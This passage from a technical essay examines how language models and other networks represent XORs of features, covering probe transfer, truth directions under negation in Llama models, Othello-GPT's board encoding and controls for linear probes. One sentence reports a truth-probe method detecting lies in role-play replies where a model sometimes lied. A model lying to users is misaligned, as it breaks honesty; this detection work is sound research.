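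In transformers trained to classify sequences of letters, simple features also explained more variance than complex ones just before the output. Features that the model had to output earlier in its answer explained more variance too. In the part of the model that processes the input, however, features that depended on more letters usually explained more variance. When the input was a string of nested brackets, the maximum depth of nesting explained the most variance in that part, although it is more complex than the type of the first bracket.

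Image models gave mixed results too. Ordinary convolutional networks represented colour, the easiest feature to learn, most strongly. Residual networks also learned colour first, but they represented shape most strongly.

Another image task is more relevant to XORs. Each picture contained three objects, and the network had to classify the properties of one and decide whether the other two matched in colour, texture and shape. Each property had only two categories, so a match is the negation of an XOR. In the last layer that processes the image spatially, the single properties explained more variance than the matches did in both kinds of network. Just before the output, the differences were very small.

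The claim that simple features are stronger is therefore too general. The tendency for single properties to be stronger than relations between them was more consistent, but its size depends on the layer and the training method. All of these networks were small and used synthetic data.

### Combinations that no output needs

Lampinen and colleagues trained their networks to report the XOR, but Llama 2 has no evident use for its puzzling XORs. The earlier experiment by Hermann and Lampinen is more relevant to those. A linear classifier could read the easy feature from their network's last hidden layer fairly well even when that feature did not predict the label. It could read the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it, and nonlinear classifiers did little better. Individual inputs stayed readable with about 80% accuracy whether or not they mattered.

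This is weaker evidence for usefulness and against by-products than it looks, because the layer had only 64 neurons for 32 varying inputs. Under these conditions, random neurons would give an estimated accuracy of about 63% for the XOR of two inputs, and less for XORs of more inputs. The superposition account would not predict a readable XOR in such a small layer either.

Hermann and Lampinen also found that training can weaken features that the task does not require. When they trained image networks to recognise one property, such as shape, colour and texture became harder to decode than in the untrained network, although a classifier could still decode them better than chance. Training might weaken useless XORs in the same way, unless those XORs depend on neurons that the network uses for something else.

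Whether a hidden layer keeps such combinations also depends on its activation function, the rule that turns a neuron's input into its output. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) compared ReLU with tanh, which levels off at −1 for very negative inputs and 1 for very positive ones. They trained networks with one hidden layer to sort four clusters of points into two classes of two clusters each. They also tested whether a linear classifier could read the other ways of dividing the clusters into pairs, which the task didn't require. During training, these other divisions became easier to read in ReLU networks and harder in tanh networks.

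The cause lies in how each neuron learns. If w is the neuron's vector of input weights, a training step changes it by an amount proportional to

Σ εᵢ f′(w · xᵢ) xᵢ

Here xᵢ is an input, εᵢ is the network's error on it multiplied by the neuron's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's current input. Suppose two clusters belong to the same class, and a neuron's input is 2 for the first and −0.5 for the second. ReLU has a slope of 1 for the first and 0 for the second, so the neuron learns only from the cluster it already responds to and becomes more specialised. Tanh has slopes of about 0.07 and 0.79, so the neuron learns mostly from the second cluster, until it responds to both.

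The team confirmed this by changing the activation functions. When they capped ReLU's output at 1, it behaved almost exactly like tanh. Shifting ReLU so that it was linear around zero had only a modest effect. The important property is therefore levelling off on both sides. Networks with up to ten hidden layers and image networks trained on photographs showed the same difference between ReLU and tanh, though its strength varied.

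One version of the task closely resembles Marks's puzzle. The four clusters were the four combinations of features a and b, and the network had one output for each feature. Neither output needed the XOR. In the ReLU networks, roughly half the hidden neurons came to respond mainly to a single cluster. Such a neuron computes a conjunction, so it contributes to the interaction vector. In the tanh networks, the neurons did not specialise this way.

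However, the four clusters were at random positions, so a linear classifier could already read the XOR from the input. The ReLU layer kept an existing combination, whereas the superposition account needs an explanation of how new ones arise. Llama 2's neurons use a gated activation function that does not level off for large inputs. By the same reasoning, they should tend to keep combinations, but this is only an inference.

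Lampinen and colleagues found much the same gap between easy and hard features with ReLU and tanh. This is consistent with Alleman and colleagues' results, because Lampinen's networks had to compute both features. The activation function matters more for combinations that the task doesn't require the network to compute.

### Neurons that respond to mixtures

Neuroscientists had already studied the same geometry in animals. They say a neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity if its response to one variable depends on another, which means it contributes to the interaction vector.

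In 2013, neuroscientists analysed recordings of 237 neurons in two monkeys' prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. The monkeys had to remember two pictures and their order, then either recognise the sequence or recall it by looking at the pictures in turn. There were 24 conditions, from four possible first pictures, three remaining second pictures and two kinds of test. One neuron responded to a particular first picture more strongly before a recognition test than before a recall test.

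The team asked how many dimensions the average responses to the 24 conditions span. The responses of simulated neurons that each responded to one variable spanned fewer than eight. The recorded neurons' responses spanned all 24 after the team enlarged the sample with relabelled copies of those neurons. A linear readout could then split the conditions into two groups in all 2²⁴ (about 17 million) possible ways, including every XOR. The number of dimensions fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. This suggests that the mixtures help the animals, although a lapse of attention could have caused both the mistakes and the fall in dimensions.

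As with the XORs in Llama 2, mixed selectivity could be useful or just a by-product, in this case of neurons receiving many inputs. It arises as a by-product in the random networks of reservoir computing. In one such network, simulated in *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex*, 99.9% of 1,000 neurons responded to a mixture of two task variables. But Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random connections only partly explained the mixtures in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex. They reproduced the pattern by letting the connections change through a simple learning rule. As in Llama 2, random connections seem to produce some of the effect and learning the rest.

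*Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* argues that nonlinear mixtures of features make a code more resistant to noise, even if nothing reads out the combination itself. On this view, the brain should use mixed codes widely, not just for tasks that require particular combinations. The accounts of Llama 2 leave out this benefit. If language models share it, training could reward an XOR that no later layer needs as a feature.

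### Decodable XORs and transfer in the same recordings

Marks was puzzled that XORs are decodable and yet probes transfer. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, measured both properties in the same neurons. On each trial, a monkey saw one of four pictures and had to release a button or keep holding it. Correct responses to two of the pictures earned a reward. Every 50 to 70 trials, the rules for all four pictures switched without warning between two sets, or contexts. Once the monkeys had seen one picture under the new rules, they performed better than chance on pictures they had not yet seen under those rules, so they must have kept track of which context was in force.

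Four pictures in two contexts give eight conditions, which can be split into equal halves in 35 ways. Three of these splits correspond to the context, the reward and the correct action. Bernardi and colleagues computed two measures:

- Shattering dimensionality is the average accuracy of linear classifiers over all the equal splits. It is high when most combinations are decodable.
- Cross-condition generalisation performance is their name for cross-condition transfer.

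Two features allow only three equal splits: a, b and their XOR. The table gives the lengths of p, q and r for the arrangements that Bernardi and colleagues describe.

| Arrangement of the four means | Lengths | XOR decodable? | Does a probe for a transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| random points | p, q and r similar | yes | no, accuracy near chance |
| two clusters, one for each value of a | only p is nonzero | no | yes |
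| square | r is zero | no | yes |
| distorted square | r is shorter than p and q | yes | yes |

Marks's argument that probes should fail applies to the top row. Each of p, q and r is a signed average of the same four means, so if the means are random, the three vectors have about the same length, which is the premise of equal salience. If a network instead starts with the means in a square and distorts it moderately, the XOR becomes decodable while probes still transfer.

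Bernardi and colleagues found in simulations that a surprisingly wide range of distortions has both properties. The transfer formula from the salience account gives an idea of the range, which is wide only when the basic features are well above the noise. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise. If p is 10s long, both accuracies exceed 99% for any length of r between about 2.3s and 8.3s. If p is 5s long, the range shrinks to between 2.3s and 3.3s, and if p is 4s long, no length of r works.

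In the recordings, both measures were high in all three brain areas studied, the hippocampus and two parts of the prefrontal cortex. They were also high in simulated multi-layer networks. Marks found the same combination of decodable XORs and transfer in Llama 2.

The transfer formula also shows that a feature and its XOR cannot both transfer. The signal is proportional to |p|² − |r|² for a probe for a, and to |r|² − |p|² for a probe for the XOR. If one probe does better than chance, the other does worse than chance, apart from any shift in its threshold. This agrees with Alleman and colleagues, who placed the four input clusters on a square and trained a network to output the XOR. Probes could read the XOR from the hidden layer but transferred poorly.

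### Transfer can be learned, and can reverse

The distorted square can develop during learning. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed monkeys as they learned a task with two contexts. One set of stimuli used blue and green to signal the contexts, and another used pink and khaki. Early on, neurons that distinguished the contexts in one set tended not to do so in the other (correlation −0.15, not significantly above zero). After learning, the correlation was 0.37, and a classifier trained on one set also worked on the other.

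If we treat these correlations as cosines between the context directions in the two stimulus sets, the vector for context grew from about the same length as the vector for its interaction with stimulus set to about 1.5 times that length. This estimate is rough because noise pulls correlations towards zero. It suggests that learning can make a basic feature more salient than its combinations. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (2023) suggests that artificial networks behave similarly. Language models also use the same features in many contexts, which could be one reason these features become more salient than their combinations.

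Transfer can also fall below chance, as the salience account predicts when r is longer than p. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, researchers trained a classifier on human hippocampal activity to tell whether a player's own position in a pursuit game was on the left or right of the screen. The same classifier was correct 73% of the time for the position of the prey the player was chasing, but only 32% of the time for the other prey, because the direction for left and right had reversed.

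### How far the comparison goes

The brain recordings show that decodable XORs and transfer are compatible, but they do not show that arbitrary XORs are common. The monkeys' tasks involved a handful of variables, all of which mattered for getting the reward, whereas a language model has thousands of features, and most pairs of them have no joint use. Shattering dimensionality is an average, so it can be high even if a particular XOR is hard to read. Neither measure shows whether the brain uses the combination.

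The XORs in these recordings could also be more basic than they look. Bernardi and colleagues illustrate their geometry with two pictures, one rewarded only in the first context and the other only in the second. Which picture the monkey sees is then the XOR of context and reward. The monkey sees the picture directly but has to infer the context, so the XOR is arguably a simpler feature than context.

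## When an XOR is itself the basic feature

A property that we describe as an XOR may be a single basic feature to the network. An account of XORs therefore has to explain why networks represent a few of them strongly and most only faintly. Researchers have closely studied two strongly represented XORs: the truth of negated statements in language models, and the ownership of discs in networks trained on the board game Othello.

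### The same four points under different names

Code two features a and b as +1 or −1 again, so that the four group means are m + a p + b q + ab r. Now let x = ab. This new feature is +1 when a and b agree, so it is their XOR up to negation. Because b² = 1, a equals xb, and the same four means become

m + x r + b q + xb p

The points are the same, but r is now the main-effect vector of x, and p is the interaction vector. Any two of the features a, b and x can serve as the basic pair, and the third is their XOR. Three features and all their XORs give seven candidates for basic features, and 28 different sets of three can produce the other four by XOR.

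Renaming also swaps p and r in the transfer formula, so a feature and its XOR cannot both transfer. Transfer therefore shows which of the two has the longer vector, but not whether that one is the basic feature.

### Truth under negation

| Statement | Country matches city | Negated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oslo is in Norway | yes | no | yes |
| Oslo is in Venezuela | no | no | no |
| Oslo is not in Norway | yes | yes | no |
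| Oslo is not in Venezuela | no | yes | yes |

Truth is the XOR of the match and negation, and the match is likewise the XOR of truth and negation. The match matters more for predicting the next word, though people may find truth the more natural unit. When Marks and Tegmark prompted Llama 2 70B with "The city of Paris is not in", the model ranked France as the most likely country. The probability it assigns to a statement also follows the match more than the truth. The correlation between truth and that probability is 0.85 for plain statements about cities and −0.63 for negated ones. For translations of Spanish words, the two figures are 0.95 and −0.89.

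Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, estimated a vector for each. They used plain and negated statements on six topics, including cities, chemical elements and animals, and took activations from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. They approximated each activation as

μ + τ t_G + τn t_P

Here μ is the mean for that topic and kind of statement, τ is +1 for true and −1 for false, and n is +1 for plain and −1 for negated. The vector t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement, while t_P points from false to true in plain statements and from true to false in negated ones. Since τn is +1 exactly when the unnegated claim is true, t_P is the vector for the match. If the match is a and negation is b, t_P is p, and t_G is r with its sign reversed.

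Bürger and colleagues used the AUROC to measure how well a direction separates true statements from false ones. The AUROC is the probability that a random true statement scores higher than a random false one, so it is 1 for perfect separation, 0.5 for chance and 0 for a perfectly reversed order. Along t_G it was 0.98 for plain and negated statements together. Along t_P it was close to 1 for plain statements and close to 0 for negated ones, even on topics the team had left out when estimating the vectors.

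Both vectors are salient, at least within the variation tied to truth. To isolate that variation, the team subtracted each dataset's mean and averaged the true and false statements separately. The first two principal components then explained more than 60% of the remaining variance and nearly coincided with t_G and t_P (cosines of 0.98 and 0.97). They explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations. Adding German translations and statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third component of similar size. The team found much the same structure in the base version of Llama 3 8B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 27B.

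These vectors explain why truth probes often fail on negated statements. A probe trained on plain statements points along t_G + t_P, while negated statements separate along t_G − t_P. The signal is therefore

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

So the probe transfers to negated statements when truth has the longer vector, and gets them backwards when the match has the longer vector. The AUROC does not depend on the probe's threshold, so this failure differs from the shifted thresholds in the salience account.

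Training on both kinds of statement cancels t_P. On topics missing from the training data, logistic regression trained this way was 94.6% accurate, and a method that Bürger and colleagues built around t_G was 93.9% accurate. On 104 replies from role-playing scenarios in which the model sometimes lied, their method was 94% accurate and logistic regression 79%. Their method could still set the threshold badly. In one test, it misclassified about 200 false statements about cities, although t_G separated true from false perfectly.

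After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane spanned by t_G and t_P, a probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. They attribute this to features that correlate with truth only within one topic. An interaction between truth and topic would behave the same way, so the same layer may contain one strong XOR and many weaker ones.

### The balance shifts with depth

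In Llama 2 13B, the directions for plain and negated statements are opposed in early layers but align in later ones. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the early layers may represent something like a close association between city and country, while later layers compute truth and make it more salient.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured this shift by probing every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. At layer 7, t_P (the vector for the match) explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G (the vector for truth) about 10%. If these shares are proportional to squared lengths, t_P is about twice as long as t_G, and the directions for plain and negated statements have a cosine of about −0.6. As the formula predicts, probes trained on plain statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones in layers 4 to 10, though they were almost perfect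 on plain ones. At layer 12 each vector explained about 33%. In the middle layers t_G explained the larger share, and probes trained on plain statements also worked on negated ones.

Bürger and colleagues also chose layer 12 for Llama 3 8B, because true and false statements separate most clearly there. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a stage in the model's processing and is not a general property of how models represent truth. That seems right for this model. Bürger and colleagues found the same structure in several other models, but they studied only one layer in each, chosen by the same rule, and that rule may tend to select layers at the transition. The shares also do not determine whether later layers lengthen the vector for truth or shorten the one for the match.

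In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared eight Llama models, again at one layer each. They trained probes on plain statements about six topics and counted transfer to the negated versions as successful if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. For a probe that compares means, this tests whether |t_G|² − |t_P|² is positive.

| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
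| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But for Llama 3.1 8B they also used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found a tie, so we would expect success on some topics and failure on others. The smaller models might have passed at a later layer. The comparison therefore shows that the sign varies between models at the chosen layers, but it doesn't separate a model's ability from how far its processing has progressed by that layer. Training the model is clearly necessary, because with random weights the AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58, even on statements of the same kind as the training data.

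*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which covers fourteen models from six families, describes a stage after the truth direction peaks in which attention and MLP layers push it in opposite ways. Model size alone probably does not explain what happens in this stage. It did not follow the number of parameters among ten models, although an earlier comparison of four had suggested that it depends on scale.

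Truth may not be a single feature across tasks. Poulis and colleagues found that probes for the truth of sums, or of claims about how many listed cities are in a country, became accurate only in later layers, and that the probes' directions were less stable from layer to layer. Asking the model to judge correctness also changed the directions. All of this evidence comes from open models, and the layer-by-layer figures come from only one model.

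### Mine and yours in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A new disc flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between it and another disc of the player's colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) introduced Othello-GPT, a small transformer that predicts legal moves from the list of previous moves. Its training data do not include the board. Nonlinear probes could still recover the position from its activations, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the network encodes the board nonlinearly.

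Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had been looking for the wrong feature. Instead of black and white, they trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). A disc is mine if it is black on black's turn or white on white's turn, so "mine" is the XOR of the disc's colour and whose turn it is, up to negation. Each probe also had to recognise empty tiles. The accuracies at four of the eight layers were:

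| Probe | First | Second | Fifth | Seventh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear, black / white / empty | 62.2% | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| nonlinear, black / white / empty | 63.4% | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| linear, mine / yours / empty | 90.9% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

Always guessing each tile's most common state at that point in the game gives 61.8%, and a linear probe on an untrained network scores about 35%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports almost identical figures for "mine" and "yours" and notes that legal moves depend only on which player owns each disc, not on its colour.

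The 75% accuracy for black and white is little better than a probe could achieve without decoding colour. Averaged over a game, about 47% of the tiles are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty tile and guessed the colour of every disc would be about 73% accurate. Colour is therefore barely linearly decodable, if at all. In the notation above, with colour as a and the turn as b, p is close to zero and r is long.

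With the features renamed, this is a counterexample to the claim that Marks tested. The network linearly represents "mine", and it probably also represents whose turn it is, since some attention heads attend only to every other move. Colour is the XOR of these two features. Nonlinear probes show that the network contains this information, but a linear probe cannot find it, so it is not represented as a direction.

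Under the superposition account, we would expect at least a faint signal for colour. For 64 tiles that vary at once and 512 neurons, its rough formula gives 68% accuracy on an XOR, which would have raised the overall score to about 83%. Training may have suppressed this incidental signal, but the formula assumes independent features and random neurons, so it is a crude guide to this network.

Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses "mine" and "yours". To change a disc's owner, they added the corresponding direction to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves predicted and the legal moves missed.

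| Change to the board | Errors without intervention | Errors after adding a linear direction | Errors after editing with a nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| change a disc's owner | 2.72 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 | 0.11 |

In Othello-GPT, a linear probe can detect which discs the latest move turned over, with an F1 score (a balance of missed discs and false alarms) of up to 97%. This is another useful XOR, because a disc has turned over if exactly one of "black before" and "black now" is true. Describing the board as "mine" and "yours" does not remove the XOR, because a disc's label then changes when the turn passes unless the disc turns over. Subtracting the probe's direction for a disc that had just turned over made the network mostly predict moves for the board without that change, and errors measured against that board fell from 1.69 to 0.49.

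Larger models seem to learn the board too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and found that the models learned very similar board features. The board representation is therefore less likely to be a quirk of one small network.

### What makes a feature basic?

Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting our preconceptions onto a network. They imagine a model of gravity with a neuron that encodes the square of the distance between two objects. The square may be the more natural unit because the force depends on it, though one could also call the neuron a nonlinear representation of distance. Without a criterion for which feature is basic, choosing between these descriptions is only a choice of vocabulary.

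By the **salience** criterion, the feature with the longer vector is basic. This makes "mine" basic in Othello-GPT at every layer that the probes covered. For statements about cities in Llama 3.1 8B, the match is basic at layer 7, the match and truth tie at layer 12, and truth is basic later. The criterion also needs data in which the two features differ often enough. If only 5% of the statements are negated, truth and the match agree on the other 95%, and their variances are hard to tell apart.

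Another criterion is sparsity, which favours features that are rarely present, because the XOR of two rare features is usually more common than either. If 5% of statements are negated and 5% of each kind are false, falsehood is present in 5% of statements but a mismatch is present in 9.5%, so falsehood and negation are the sparser pair. Sparsity depends on the text and not the network, so it favours truth over the match at every layer, including the early ones where the match is stronger. It is little help with Othello, where "black" and "mine" each apply to about half of the discs. Counting vectors works better there. Describing the board by owner requires one vector for each tile and no interaction with the turn, whereas describing it by colour requires an interaction for every tile. At layer 12 of Llama 3, however, truth and the match both need a vector whatever we call them, so counting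 vectors doesn't favour either.

If a basic feature is one the model uses, the interventions show that "mine" is basic in Othello-GPT. For truth, Marks and Tegmark asked Llama 2 13B to label Spanish translations as true or false and shifted its activations along directions taken from statements about cities. They scored the effect from 0 (no change) to 1 (as confident in the new label as for statements that deserve it). A direction from plain statements, which combines truth and the match, scored 0.77 for making false statements look true. A direction from plain and negated statements together, which isolates truth, scored 0.85. The translations were all plain statements, so the match would have been just as good a guide to their labels. The higher score for the direction that isolates truth therefore suggests that the model's answer depends mainly on truth.

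Their result for number comparisons was less tidy. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" ones reduced the score from 0.71 to 0.26. In this model, the two kinds of comparison separate in opposite directions, so the combined direction may have been too short to have much effect.

Both features can also become basic because they are useful. The match helps to predict the next word, and truth may help to predict later text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur with other true statements, and false with false. The network first memorised individual facts. Much later in training, it learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. So training can reward a network for representing truth even when it isn't being trained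 to judge truth.

Bürger and colleagues also consider how widely a feature applies. They described the plane with t_G and t_P, rather than with one truth direction for plain statements and another for negated ones, because true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along t_G but not along t_P. By this standard, truth is more basic than the match even at layer 12, where the two explain equal shares of the variance.

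These cases support Shah's view that the salient XORs are the useful ones. "Mine", "turned over" and truth are all strong, and researchers have shown by intervention that models use them. Colour is useless for choosing legal moves and has hardly any linear signal. The evidence is one-sided, though, because researchers mostly study features they already expect to matter.

The Othello model gives a partial answer to Marks's question about what in the network makes the difference. Some of its attention heads attend only to the current player's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's, so they can pass on who placed each disc without first working out its colour. Later layers then only have to correct for discs that have turned over. We describe "mine" as an XOR, but the network need not compute it as one. Truth is different. The match is strong several layers before truth is, which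 suggests that the model computes truth from the match and then makes truth more salient. This would be an example of the promotion that the tagging account describes, but ordinary weights that write a useful feature strongly would be enough to produce it.

The list of basic features Marks hoped for would therefore have to specify a layer, and for statements about cities it might have to include the match, the negation and their XOR.

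## What probes and their controls can tell apart

Most of the evidence that language models represent XORs comes from the accuracy of linear probes. A probe can score well for reasons unrelated to the XOR, and its accuracy is a poor measure of how strong the XOR is. Controls can rule out these reasons, and a direct estimate of the interaction vector r gives the XOR's strength.

### Accuracy on new statements

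Marks's probes were trained on about 2,400 statements, each represented in 5,120 dimensions, so they could have fitted almost any labels, even random ones. Only their accuracy on held-out statements is therefore informative.

Held-out accuracy has a margin of error too. With 600 test statements and a true accuracy of 75%, two standard errors are about 3.5 percentage points, so a probe would have to reach about 79% to clearly beat OR.

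The test statements must also be independent of the training statements. *Inside the Loop* (2026), a study of small transformers that trace paths through permutations, uses 5,000 prompts with five questions each. It puts all five questions from a prompt in either the training set or the test set, so no permutation occurs in both. For Marks's data, this would mean putting all statements about a city in the same set. A probe could then no longer gain or lose accuracy by memorising which cities go with which label.

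### The right baseline

The 75% baseline for OR applies only if the four combinations of a and b are equally common. If each feature is independently present in 10% of statements, both are present in only 1%, and OR matches XOR on the other 99%. Reporting accuracy separately for each combination avoids this problem. If there is no interaction vector and the noise is symmetric, a linear probe can't exceed 50% accuracy on all four combinations at once.

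For XORs of more features, the baseline depends on which simpler combinations the probe can already read. With all combinations equally common, the highest accuracies without the XOR itself are:

| XOR of | If the network encodes only the features | If it also encodes the XOR of every pair |
|---|---|---|
| two features | 75% | not applicable |
| three features | 75% | 87.5% |
| four features | 68.75% | 87.5% |

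If Llama 2 encodes XORs of pairs of features, a probe's 85% accuracy on the XOR of three features would be no evidence that the model encodes the three-way XOR.

A stricter test for pairs centres the statements with and without b separately, which removes the main-effect vector q. If r is zero, the group means then depend only on a, which is unrelated to the XOR in balanced data, so the baseline falls from 75% to 50%. Marks's XOR probes stayed accurate after this step, which is stronger evidence than beating OR. Computing the means from the training statements alone keeps information about the test statements from leaking into the probe.

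### Random labels

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether a probe reads a property from the network or learns it from the training labels. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained a second probe to predict it. The network can't have encoded these labels, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels.

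In tests on ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe predicted parts of speech with 97.2% accuracy and random labels with 71.2%, while a nonlinear probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Because the nonlinear probe learned random labels almost as well as real ones, its success is much weaker evidence about what ELMo represents. A nonlinear probe is even less suitable for testing whether a model represents the XOR of two features, a and b, because the probe can compute the XOR itself.

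A useful control for Marks's data would give each pair of city and country a random label. The plain statement and its negation would share that label, just as they share the same value of "not" XOR truth. With Marks's random split, about 80% of test statements have their counterpart in the training set, so a probe that memorised the pairs perfectly would score about 90% on the random labels (80% from memory and half of the remaining 20% by guessing). Comparing a probe trained on these labels with the real probe would show how much of the real probe's accuracy memorisation could explain.

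Shuffling labels completely is a weaker control because it destroys any pattern the probe could exploit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that probes for parity, the XOR of many bits, reached at least 99.97% accuracy with real labels and 49.8% to 50.2% with shuffled labels. This rules out overfitting, but the probes could still be using a cue that correlates with the real labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether inserting a hidden state from a model's reasoning into another run will succeed. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To test for this, one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves the success rate at each position unchanged. All 50 real probes beat this control, on average by 0.284 AUROC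 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. In an XOR experiment, a researcher could similarly shuffle labels only among statements of the same length to check whether the probe relies on length.

### Networks without training

A probe can also succeed because the input or the architecture makes a property readable without any training of the network. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) reports that linear probes predicted the drug-likeness of molecules with a score of 0.586 from a trained network and 0.581 from the same network with random weights. Only the trained network could generate promising molecules, so it had learned something that these probes did not detect.

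*Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes information that can be decoded from information that emerges in pre-training. Information that emerges in pre-training should be easier to decode from the trained network than from a matched random one. By this standard, Marks's XOR of "Alice" and "not" emerges in training.

Random networks differ from one another, so comparing a trained model with only one of them may mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares Pythia-160m with 100 random versions of it. Probes are trained to predict the coordinates of places from each model, and in the final layers those for the trained model do better than those for the random ones by about 25 standard deviations. If the XOR probe for Llama 2 beat the probes for all 100 shuffled copies, the chance of that result without any effect of training would be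 about 1%.

*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a negative probe result is only weak evidence that a feature is absent. Marks's shuffled network may therefore still contain an XOR represented too weakly for a probe to detect.

### Estimating the interaction vector

Such a faint XOR may still be measurable from the four group means. This is difficult because an estimate of r contains random error, which adds up to a considerable length over thousands of dimensions.

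Suppose N statements are divided equally among the four combinations, and the noise has standard deviation s in each of d dimensions. The estimate is r + e, where e has mean zero. Its expected squared length is

|r|² + d s²/N

For 3,000 statements in 5,120 dimensions, the extra term is about 1.7s², so the estimate of r will be about 1.3s long even if r is zero. A real interaction vector of that length would let a probe read the XOR with 90% accuracy.

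To remove this bias, the researcher can split the statements into two halves, estimate r from each, and take the inner product of the estimates:

(r + e₁) · (r + e₂) = |r|² + r · e₁ + r · e₂ + e₁ · e₂

The two errors are independent and average zero, so the last three terms also average zero and the expected result is exactly |r|². A single result can be negative when r is very short, but replacing negative results with zero would bring back some of the bias.

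This method can detect XORs that probe accuracy misses. If r is zero, the result has a standard deviation of 2s²√d/N, or about 0.05s² in this example. An interaction vector of length 0.31s would stand out by two standard deviations, even though a perfect probe along it would be only 62% accurate. Applying the method to Marks's shuffled network would show whether the XOR is absent.

Real noise varies more in some directions than in others, which makes the method less sensitive. If the same total noise were concentrated in effectively 25 dimensions, the detectable length would rise to about 1.2s. To find the spread for real data, a researcher can subtract the four group means, then repeatedly shuffle the remaining deviations among the groups and redo the calculation after each shuffle.

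The two halves should not share any cities, because shared cities would make their errors similar. Each statement should also be in the same half as its negation, so that anything the city adds equally to both statements cancels out in the XOR of "Alice" and "not".

The same method gives the length of p, so researchers can report the ratio of r's length to p's instead of probe accuracy. This ratio also needs the correction, because if p is 3s long and r is zero, uncorrected estimates from 3,000 statements would make r look 40% as long as p.

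The corrected ratio could help distinguish mechanisms. By the earlier calculations, it would be about 0.45 if the XOR came from one conjunction represented as strongly as each feature. It would be 0.34 in Newgas's example, and 0.08 for random neurons that each receive 100 equally weighted features.

Transfer by a probe that corrects for noise depends on the noise-weighted lengths. A researcher can estimate these by inserting the inverse noise covariance Σ⁻¹ between the two estimates of r. If there are fewer statements than dimensions, the estimate of Σ has no inverse unless the researcher regularises it, and regularising affects the result.

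### Predicting activations from features

The backwards probe of Shen and colleagues, which they call an encoding probe, reaches a similar measurement by another route.

After they trained wav2vec2 to identify speakers, ordinary probes could still read speech sounds from its top layers, even though the sounds contributed almost nothing to those layers' activations. When they left the speaker's identity out of the analysis, nearly all the variance in the activations went unexplained.

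Comparing features of different kinds is less reliable, because a feature's measured contribution can depend on how many numbers represent it. Shen and colleagues represented each word with 100 numbers, and reducing these to 25 cut the words' measured contribution to 57%. XORs avoid this problem because a, b and ab are each a single number.

In balanced data, a least-squares fit of the activations to a, b and ab gives exactly the vectors p, q and r. Leaving out ab should then raise the unexplained variance by |r|². On held-out statements, however, errors in the fitted vector reduce the expected increase to

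|r|² − d s²/N

With 2,400 training statements in 5,120 dimensions, this is zero when r is 1.46s long. A perfect probe would be 93% accurate at that length, so an encoding probe could entirely miss a readable XOR. Penalising large coefficients reduces the problem. The problem hardly affected Shen and colleagues, who had about 200,000 examples and only 768 dimensions. For data like Marks's, the split-half method is safer.

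Encoding probes can also include features that correlate with the XOR, such as refusals. Adding those features should reduce the contribution of ab if the pooling explanation is right, but that contribution should remain if shared neurons produce the XOR. The test works only if the researcher thinks of the right features. The circuit tracing in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* avoids this limitation.

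Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, also recommend predicting activations from features. In one simulation, networks received a complicated transformation of two coordinates. Linear probes recovered the coordinates perfectly from networks trained to report them, and almost perfectly from sufficiently wide random networks. The reverse prediction separated them:

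| Network | Share of variance explained by the two coordinates |
|---|---|
| random weights | about 20% |
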